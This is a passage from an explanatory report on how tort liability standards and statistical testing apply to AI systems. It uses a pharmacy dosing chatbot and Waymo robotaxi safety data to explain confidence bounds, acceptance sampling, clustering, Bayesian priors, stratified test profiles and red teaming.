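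In 2017, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed a fixed safety margin for automated vehicles. A manufacturer would meet its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Because a single operating system in effect drives the whole fleet, Geistfeld would judge it on fleet-wide data, regardless of the circumstances of a particular crash. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the insurance premium.

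One chatbot serves every customer, just as one operating system runs every vehicle in a fleet, so fleet-wide data suit it too. But Geistfeld's protection covers only a system that is working properly, and programming errors that cause a malfunction would still lead to strict liability. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which can state a dangerous dose because of one randomly sampled token, even when the program has no error. A factor of two is also a crude standard, since some firms could do much better at little cost.

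### The evidence from Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the fullest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the figure of about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82 percent below the human rate of 3.77.

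Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that federal regulators require and includes crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same areas, cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since about 32 percent of them are never reported to the police, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

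The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers had to judge from the crash reports which ones met that standard, and kept 22 percent of 736 crashes across several companies. The reduction was 81 percent for injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

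This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than average drivers, but Waymo states that the comparison does not aim to establish a reasonable level of safety. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, which a reasonable driver would not be. In other research, Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its cars also haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result about deaths alone.

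Britain has chosen the more demanding comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the criminal law on careless driving. The standard determines which vehicles may go on the road, so it doesn't settle negligence claims, but it is closer to reasonable care than an average is. For the pharmacy chain, the equivalent would be a careful and competent pharmacist, who would ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose. Like Waymo, the chain would then have difficulty finding a failure rate for careful people alone. It could give a panel of pharmacists the same test questions as the chatbot, though people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

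### What an average can hide

Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses, a problem that its crash rates don't show. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 such cases that school year. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

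On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, without a crash. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not completely fixed the problem.

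A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. If one hit a child, the family's lawyer would ask why the company kept driving near schools after it knew about the problem, and the company could not answer that by citing a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. Under the Hand formula, a court would also have to consider that specific precaution. Suspending the service has drawbacks, such as people making trips in less safe cars instead, but the company would have to show that it had weighed them.

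Berz argues more generally that courts can't judge reasonableness by statistical superiority alone. The size of the risk matters, but so do the severity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of the activity. A system can also improve the average outcome while putting a minority at greater risk, such as patients with rare conditions or groups that seldom appear in its training data. Berz thinks a doctor who knows a tool is less reliable for a patient's group may have to tell the patient.

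The filtered chatbot could have the same fault. If questions about infants make up 1 percent of its conversations but half of its 240 failures a year, it fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations about infants and 1 in 99,000 of the rest. The overall rate is still 1 in 50,000. A chain that looked only at the overall rate would miss the obvious precaution of sending questions about infants to a pharmacist.

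Berz mainly discusses whether doctors must use or follow a more accurate machine, and the objection is stronger there because a doctor can examine the patient. The chain sets rules for a million conversations a month, so it has to think in rates. But it can calculate those rates separately for the groups most at risk, and it should act on a known fault even when the overall failure rate is low.

### The case for strict liability

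The filtered chatbot still injures 2.4 people a year on the original assumptions. If reasonable care required only the filter, those customers have no negligence claim and bear the cost of their injuries. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a similar problem with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to other people, negligence may not be an adequate framework.

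American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider whether a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful, and whether the activity is in common use. Some scholars argue that certain uses of AI in health care could qualify. The pharmacy chatbot probably wouldn't, since 2.4 injuries in 12 million conversations is a small risk and chatbots are now very common.

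An economic argument also supports strict liability, even when the activity isn't unusual. The chain would still have good reason to buy the filter, because spending $200,000 would save it $480,000 in compensation. But it would have to pay for the remaining $120,000 of harm too, which would give it a reason to look for precautions that no plaintiff has thought of, or to stop the chatbot from answering the riskiest questions. Under negligence, a chain that has already taken reasonable care doesn't pay for that harm. Strict liability would also spare the court from deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

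The main objection to strict liability is that it makes the chain pay for the harm its chatbot causes without giving it credit for the harm the chatbot prevents. Suppose that without the chatbot, customers would rely on guesses and web searches that injure ten of them a year. The chatbot makes them safer, but the chain might shut it down to avoid paying for the 2.4 injuries it still causes. Diamantis similarly argues that strict liability discourages innovation and puts domestic firms at a disadvantage.

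Other scholars doubt that AI needs special treatment. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses economic analysis to dispute the common view that AI's opacity and unpredictability make existing liability rules inadequate. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general common-law rules can deal with new technologies and that legislators should rarely intervene. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes a range of approaches to AI instead of one, which seems sensible given how much its uses differ. Strict liability is most attractive where nobody can estimate the inputs to the Hand formula, because a court then has little basis for judging whether a firm was careful.

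### Setting the threshold before testing

The chain should choose a threshold before it sees any results. Suppose it measures a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and then announces that anything below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. A jury may suspect that it would have accepted 1 in 1,000 if the result had been worse. The same threshold is much better evidence if managers signed and dated it before the test. Setting it early also makes it harder for them to lower the standard when a launch is late.

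Waymo publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance, and waits to run each comparison until it expects to have enough miles to detect a difference. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk.

The chain should also write down its reasons for the limit, because the customer's lawyer will ask where the number came from. It could set a limit of 1 failure in 50,000 for all conversations and apply the same limit separately to questions about infants. The document would give the assumed share of failures that injure someone, the precautions the chain rejected and what each would have cost. The chain should also commit in the document to fixing any known fault that is cheap to fix, even if the failure rate is within the limit. No amount of testing could show that the chatbot meets a limit of zero, and a single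 failure would break the chain's own policy. Even showing that it meets a limit of 1 in 50,000 takes far more than 2,000 test conversations.

A written threshold can hurt the chain in court, because the customer's lawyer can tell the jury that the chain decided in advance to accept 240 dangerous answers a year. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, and condemned the company for balancing lives against profits when it could have fixed the design cheaply. The chain's document would be just as damaging if it showed that managers had rejected a $200,000 filter that would have prevented $480,000 of injuries. If they bought the filter and rejected only the $3 million review, the document would give the jury a reason to think they were careful. Without a written threshold, the chain would still accept some number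 of dangerous answers, and its managers would have to explain that number from memory.

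## How many test runs a claim about failure needs

The pharmacy chain's limit is 1 failure in 50,000 conversations. A chatbot that failed ten times as often, in 1 conversation in 5,000, would still have about a two in three chance of completing 2,000 test conversations without a failure. The second March test, which found no failures, is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot meets the limit.

### Tests without a failure

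Suppose each test conversation has the same probability $p$ of a failure, and no conversation affects another. One conversation passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chain wants a bad chatbot to have little chance of passing. At 95 percent confidence, the usual level, a chatbot with failure rate $p$ may pass at most 5 percent of the time. If $C$ is the confidence level, the chain needs $(1-p)^n \le 1-C$, and taking logarithms gives

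$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 | 20 |

If a model handles a million conversations a month, a test of 2,995 conversations with no failures is compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 dangerous doses a month. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound stays at zero when a test finds no failures, so the customer's lawyer can't present 1,000 a month as an estimate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents, and warns that it is not a universal sample size.

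Engineers use the "rule of three" to estimate the upper confidence bound on the failure rate quickly. After $n$ clean runs, the bound is about $3/n$, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. For the second March test, the bound is 0.15 percent, or 1 in 667. The chain's statistician could therefore defend a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, but not a claim that it is anywhere near as low as 1 in 50,000.

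The chain can run fewer tests by including only conversations in which a dose might come up. If those are a fifth of the total, 1 failure in 50,000 conversations is the same as 1 in 10,000 dosing conversations, and supporting that claim takes 29,956 clean runs instead of 149,786. This works only if the chatbot never states a dose in the other conversations. The separate limit for infants is much harder to test. If questions about infants make up 1 percent of conversations, the chatbot receives 120,000 of them a year, and the chain would need to test more than that.

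The confidence level is a choice, and it measures how often a bad chatbot would fail the test, not how likely this chatbot is to be good. Lawyers can easily confuse it with the civil standard of proof. A civil claim only has to be more than 50 percent likely, so the chain's lawyer might argue that 50 percent confidence is enough. At that level, the chain would need only 693 clean runs to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but a chatbot with exactly that rate would pass half the time. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for vehicle components.

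*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the required confidence level on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and that the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If a safe model never fails, this means 99 percent confidence. Reaching that level for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 independent runs with no failures.

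### Tests with some failures

The first March test found three failures in 2,000 conversations. The observed rate is 0.15 percent, but the true rate could be higher. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate $U$ at which a test would produce that few failures only 5 percent of the time. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, it solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 1-C.$$

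For three failures in 2,000 runs, $U$ is 0.39 percent, or about 1 in 258. With no failures, the equation reduces to the formula for clean runs.

Each failure during testing increases the number of runs needed to support a claim. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the chain needs 2,995 runs with no failures, about 4,740 with one and about 7,750 with three. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for software controlling a simulated robot, where showing a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence took 45 runs with no failures and 77 with one.

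The two March tests are also weak evidence that the filter works. If the filter did nothing and three failures fell at random across two equal tests, all three would land in the first test 1 time in 8. The chain could get better evidence by sending the three failed answers through the filter. That would show whether the filter blocks them, but not how many other failures it misses.

### Accepting a batch from a sample

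Manufacturers dealt with a similar problem in the 1920s, when Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to judge a batch of parts without inspecting every one. Their method, acceptance sampling, sets a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The American military adopted sampling tables for its purchases and issued them as MIL-STD-105 in 1950. The Defense Department cancelled that standard in 1995, but the international standard, ISO 2859-1, uses much the same system.

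A sampling plan's consumer's risk is the probability that a bad batch passes, and its producer's risk is the probability that a good batch fails. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows both, since it gives the probability of acceptance at every true defect rate. *Phasing out Monte Carlo* (2026) describes how such curves are used to decide whether to release a batch of medicine or pay for a mile of pavement.

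Suppose the chain tests 299 conversations and allows no failures. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 percent would pass the test 5 percent of the time, which is the consumer's risk. But a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would fail the test 26 percent of the time, so the plan would often reject a chatbot that the chain would be happy to use.

Allowing a few failures in a larger sample reduces that problem. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance sampling to the labelled data that developers use to train AI models. The procedure starts by allowing no failures, then raises the number allowed by one until a single sample size keeps both risks within their limits. If the chain wants both risks at 5 percent and treats a 0.1 percent failure rate as good and 1 percent as bad, the procedure stops at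 628 runs with two failures allowed.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 299 runs, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 628 runs, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Under the larger plan, the chain might have to defend launching after a test that found two dangerous doses. The plan justifies accepting the overall failure rate, but the chain would still have to investigate both failures and correct any underlying fault that is easy to fix.

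Vendors may quote an acceptable quality level, or AQL, which ISO 2859-1 now calls the acceptance quality limit. This is the defect rate that a sampling plan is designed to accept most of the time, but it is easy to mistake for a maximum. One plan in the military tables for an AQL of 0.1 percent inspects 125 items and allows no defects, yet a batch with 2.4 percent defective would still pass 5 percent of the time. The standards partly compensate by requiring stricter inspection when two of five successive batches fail, but this is little help to a chain that tests only once before launch.

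The chain also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, the size that allows one failure at the same confidence. A chatbot with a 1 percent failure rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. *CORE-RL* recommends enlarging a test only when early results are promising, which can save money. Klie and colleagues describe double sampling, which allows this but, unlike retesting until the chatbot passes, includes the second sample in the plan and its risk calculations from the start.

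### Where a chatbot differs from a batch of parts

A factory inspector samples a batch that already exists, and customers receive the parts that pass. When the chain tests its chatbot in March, it can't sample the conversations that the chatbot will hold in June, so it has to assume that they will resemble the test conversations and that neither the chain nor the developer will have changed the system by then. The nearest equivalent to a batch is one fixed version of the chatbot, used by a stable mix of customers.

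Customers' questions also vary more than bolts from one machine, which are meant to be identical. A random sample of bolts represents the batch fairly well, but test questions that employees make up may not represent what customers ask. A factory that rejects a batch can inspect every bolt and replace the bad ones, while a customer may have acted on a dangerous answer long before anyone finds it.

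### Running the same prompts many times

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that every run adds new information, but repeated runs of the same prompt add much less. If the chatbot has answered a question about ibuprofen for adults correctly nine times, a tenth correct answer adds little, and all ten are poor evidence of how well it will answer questions about paracetamol for infants.

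Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if every prompt has the same probability of failure, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With $m$ runs of each prompt, the design effect is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and dividing the number of runs by $D$ gives the effective sample size. Suppose the chain runs 300 prompts ten times each and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 runs carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none fails, the upper confidence bound is roughly 0.55 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which allows 5,500 failures a month instead of 1,000.

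Repeating each prompt more times hardly helps. With 100 runs of each prompt, the chain would have 30,000 runs, equivalent to about 594 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that repeated runs of one prompt can never be equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent runs, or two in this example. On one benchmark in the paper, models rated the same items ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

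Other measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, repeated its 225 items for a total of 6,750 runs. Treating those runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

The correlation for dosing questions may be different, and a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it. The chain can avoid the problem by running 3,000 different prompts once each. The prompts need to differ in substance, since 300 rewordings of each of ten questions would still be clustered. If the chain has made its chatbot fully deterministic, the correlation is 1, and repeating a prompt would add no information.

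### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Repetition is more useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally. Broadwater, who compared 3 and 100 runs per prompt, calls the method Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, after the stress tests that engineers use on electronics. From December 2025 to January 2026, Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each prompt had 100 runs at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and another model graded the answers.

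Running each prompt more times changed how two of the models compared. After three runs per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma scored 0.978, so a buyer might have treated them as equal. After 100 runs, Broadwater estimated 7,821 failures per 100,000 uses for GPT-OSS-20B and 19,504 for Gemma, about two and a half times as many. When only harmful answers counted, the ratio was more than four to one.

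Extra runs can't explain all of that change. Repetition makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. When the grades from the 100-run test are converted to the three-run test's scale, GPT-OSS-20B scores about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88, both well below their original scores. The tests probably differed in something besides the number of runs, such as how they were graded. The experiment is better evidence that short tests miss rare failures than that they make every model look safer.

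Broadwater treats runs as independent for simplicity and warns that this may make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. If runs of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 runs per model at temperature zero would provide only as much information as about 178 independent runs. For the comparison of temperatures, Broadwater calculates the error bars by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for this correlation.

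### Government guidance on the statistics

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The chain's tests could give a precise estimate of accuracy on its 300 prompts and still leave a lot of uncertainty about other questions customers might ask. A jury will mostly care about accuracy on the wider group, because the injured customer probably didn't ask one of the 300.

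The report covers tests of 22 models on three benchmarks and recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On a logic task, they answered each question less consistently, but their scores varied less between questions. The table problems therefore call for more questions, while repeated runs are more useful for the logic task.

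These methods suit benchmarks on which models make plenty of mistakes. A dosing test with no failures has no variation to analyse, so the chain would still rely on the binomial bound. NIST's other document, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, came out as a draft in January 2026, was open for comment until the end of March, and described its practices as voluntary. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advised evaluators to balance the number of questions and repeated trials against their budget, but left the interpretation of results out of its scope. An expert witness could cite this guidance to criticise the chain for ignoring clustering, but it would be less useful for arguing that 3,000 runs were enough.

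### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical amount of testing could confirm that they do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

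Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the formula for clean runs, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) adds that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but by then they would be widely deployed. Waymo's cars have since driven almost that distance without a human driver by carrying the public.

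In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail before it has run for as long again. The chatbot's 2,995 clean test conversations equal about two hours of normal traffic, so on that evidence alone there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail within the next two hours of normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce new faults, so engineers have to observe another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

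The chain's limit of 1 in 50,000 is much less demanding than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly, and the chain can run many test conversations at once. In Broadwater's cost example, 11,250 runs cost about 95 cents, including automated grading, so 149,786 runs would cost about $13 at the same rate. Longer conversations with a better model would cost more, but probably not enough to excuse a chain for doing only 2,000 runs.

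Grading is the larger expense. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each answer would need about 2,500 hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, notes that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the grading can be trusted, and a grader that misses one dangerous dose in ten weakens even a very large test.

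The old limit still applies to the most serious harm. To show directly that fewer than one conversation in a billion leads to a death, the chain would need about three billion conversations without a death, or 250 years of traffic. So it has to count dangerous doses instead and estimate how often they kill.

Researchers are also looking for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur using fewer runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) starts from conditions in which failures are more common and extrapolates to ordinary ones. One of its direct checks found 8 failures in 100,000 runs. The method's estimates become less certain the further they extrapolate, so a court would probably want a direct check as well.

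### Adding earlier evidence

The formulas so far don't use anything the chain knew before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes how likely different failure rates seemed beforehand, and update it with the results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a cautious version that needs only a partial prior, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a target. The method then assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits this belief.

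The cautious method can require much less testing than the ordinary formula when the prior is strong, but it requires more when the prior is weak. In Kalra and Paddock's example, the ordinary formula requires 275 million miles. The cautious method requires 69 million if the engineers were already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if they were only 10 percent confident.

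The same method works for the pharmacy chatbot. Let $\theta$ be the chain's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal $g$. To reach probability $c$ that the rate is below a less strict limit $p$, the chain needs

$$n = \frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{\theta(1-c)}{(1-\theta)c}\right]}{\ln\left[\dfrac{1-p}{1-g}\right]}$$

clean runs. Suppose the goal is 1 in 10,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000 and $c$ is 95 percent. A chain with 90 percent prior confidence needs 830 runs, and one with 10 percent needs 5,710, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula. However many clean runs it adds, this prior never supports a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000.

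The result is a probability about the chatbot itself, which is closer to what a jury has to decide. But the customer's lawyer will ask where the 90 percent came from. The best support would be evidence about the dose filter, because it is ordinary software that the chain can check against every medicine on its list. A good record with earlier products is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts out knowing nothing and sees $s$ successes in $s$ similar projects should put the chance of another success at $(s+1)/(s+2)$. The chain would need a record of eight similar chatbots, all successful, to justify 90 percent this way.

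Later research relaxes some of the assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the cautious method to test runs that may affect one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes combining the method with staged deployment, in which a firm gradually releases a system as evidence of its safe operation accumulates. If the chain first offered the chatbot to 1 percent of its customers, it would handle 10,000 conversations a month. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then cause about 10 failures a month instead of 1,000, and the chain would collect 2,995 real conversations to grade in about nine days.

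## Whether the test cases represent real use

A test of 2,995 conversations without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only for the kind of conversation that the pharmacy chain sampled. If employees wrote the questions, they are usually tidier than customers' messages, and the chatbot could fail far more often on a worried parent's question than on anything in the test. Running more of the employees' questions would give a more precise failure rate for those questions, but it wouldn't show how often the chatbot fails with customers.

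### Building an operational profile

An operational profile describes the inputs a system meets in real use and how often each kind occurs. Software engineers have long used such profiles to choose test cases. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models.

The chain starts by listing differences in use that might affect how well the chatbot answers, including the subject of the question, the patient's age, the customer's language and whether the question comes first or after ten other messages.

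Next, the chain estimates how often each kind of message occurs. Before launch there are no chatbot conversations to count, so it can use questions that customers type into its website's search box or ask its pharmacists by phone. A small pilot would give better figures. Employees then sort a random sample of the messages into the kinds on the list. If 20 of 2,000 messages are about doses for infants, the estimated share is 1 percent, although the true share could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

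These shares can change quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51 percent of American conversations were about elections or voting (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). The share was more than 5 percent on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A test weighted by the earlier figure would have given election questions about a tenth of their share of Election Day use, when a wrong answer about polling hours could do the most harm.

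The third step is to add rare but severe cases, even if the sorted sample contains none. A pharmacist would probably suggest customers who have kidney disease, take blood thinners or have already taken too much. The chain then treats each important kind of use as a separate group, or stratum, and draws test conversations at random from each. It can sample the dangerous strata more heavily than their share of traffic.

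Finally, it reweights the results. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real conversations, and $k_h$ of its $n_h$ test runs fail, the estimated overall failure rate is

$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose the chain runs 10,000 test conversations in three strata:

| Stratum | Share of real use | Test runs | Failures | Failure rate | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
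| No question about a dose | 80% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doses for adults and older children | 19% | 4,000 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 95 |
| Doses for infants | 1% | 4,000 | 8 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| All conversations, reweighted | 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 8,700 | 115 |

Without reweighting, ten failures in 10,000 runs would imply 1,000 failures a month, almost nine times the reweighted estimate. Either way, the chatbot fails more often than the chain's limit of 1 in 50,000, and its failure rate for infants is even higher.

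The 2,000 clean runs in the first row don't rule out as many as about 1,200 dangerous doses a month. As in the second March test, they put the upper confidence bound at 0.15 percent, which is applied here to 800,000 routine conversations. To bound the total, the chain can calculate each stratum's bound at 98.3 percent confidence, so that the three risks of error sum to 5 percent, and add the three bounds, which gives about 2,000 failures a month. If a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations contained one failure, the bound would be much tighter, at about 470, but only about 100 of those conversations would concern infants.

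The chain can have both if pharmacists read fewer of the answers in the routine stratum. Software can search those answers for any stated amount of medicine, and pharmacists can read only the few it flags. If this process found no dangerous dose in 200,000 routine conversations, the bound on the total would fall to roughly 430 a month, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be in the adult stratum.

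Strata are also useful when the mix of customers changes. If a winter virus raised the share of infant questions from 1 to 10 percent and lowered the share of routine ones by the same amount, the chain could put the new shares into the formula and expect 295 failures a month instead of 115. It would not need a new test as long as the failure rate within each stratum stayed the same.

### Random sampling and red teaming

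Red teaming is a search for inputs that make a system fail. People or other models try anything that might work, such as misspellings, false claims about a doctor's instructions or very long conversations.

A search can find failures that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose the chatbot confuses concentrated drops for infants with a weaker syrup for older children, and this causes a failure in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure, but the fault would affect ten customers a month. A pharmacist who suspected the confusion might find it in an afternoon of testing.

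But the pharmacist's results don't measure how often the model fails in real use. If 20 of 200 questions about the two products produced a dangerous dose, the 10 percent rate would apply only to questions the pharmacist chose because they seemed likely to make the model fail.

Asgari and colleagues measured how far the two aims can diverge. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared seven ways of choosing which reviews to check. On one set of 1,821 reviews, the model was wrong 7.75 percent of the time. Random samples of 200 contained 16.7 errors on average, or 8.4 percent, close to the true rate. A method that favoured reviews on which the model was less confident found 85.3 errors, or 43 percent of its sample. To recover the true rate from such a sample, the tester has to give less weight to reviews the method was more likely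 to pick.

Stratifying didn't guarantee a good estimate either. One method that stratified the reviews by the model's confidence found about 70 errors but gave the worst estimate of accuracy, while simple random sampling was among the best. The experiment covered only one small classifier and one task, so the ranking may not hold for a chatbot.

In court, a report on a random sample supports a claim about how often the chatbot fails, while a red-team record supports a claim that the chain looked for foreseeable harms and fixed those it found. To be convincing, the record should state who searched, for how long, what they tried and what the chain changed afterwards. A red team's failure to find problems proves little about the failure rate, since the team could also find nothing by searching poorly. Like the March report, the record would help the customer's case if managers had ignored a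 failure it described.

The chain should keep the two sets of results separate. Otherwise the customer's lawyer can quote the red team's 10 percent as the chatbot's failure rate, or the chain can make the rate look better by adding red-team questions whose answers it has already fixed. Those questions are still useful for checking later versions, but they no longer represent what customers ask, because engineers have adjusted the chatbot to pass them.

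### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A failure can be too rare to appear in a random sample and too obscure for a red team to find. Researchers have tried to estimate how often such failures occur without having observed one.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often text from a precisely specified source would lead a small model to produce one particular rare token. The models always chose the highest-scoring token. Some methods searched for inputs that produced the rare token, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. Others ran ordinary inputs and extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. On one model, the average error score across eight kinds of text was 2.2 for the best search method, 3.8 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 for a constant guess. The pharmacy chain couldn't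 use either approach directly, because it can't see inside the model it rents or write down the exact probability of every customer's message.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that produces them and returns an estimate of zero, while extrapolation can overestimate their probability. The paper's own method divides a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose 1 in 100 inputs brings the model somewhat close to a failure, 1 in 100 of those brings it very close, and 1 in 100 of those produces the failure. Multiplying these rates gives a failure rate of one in a million, and the tester only has to estimate rates of 1 in 100.

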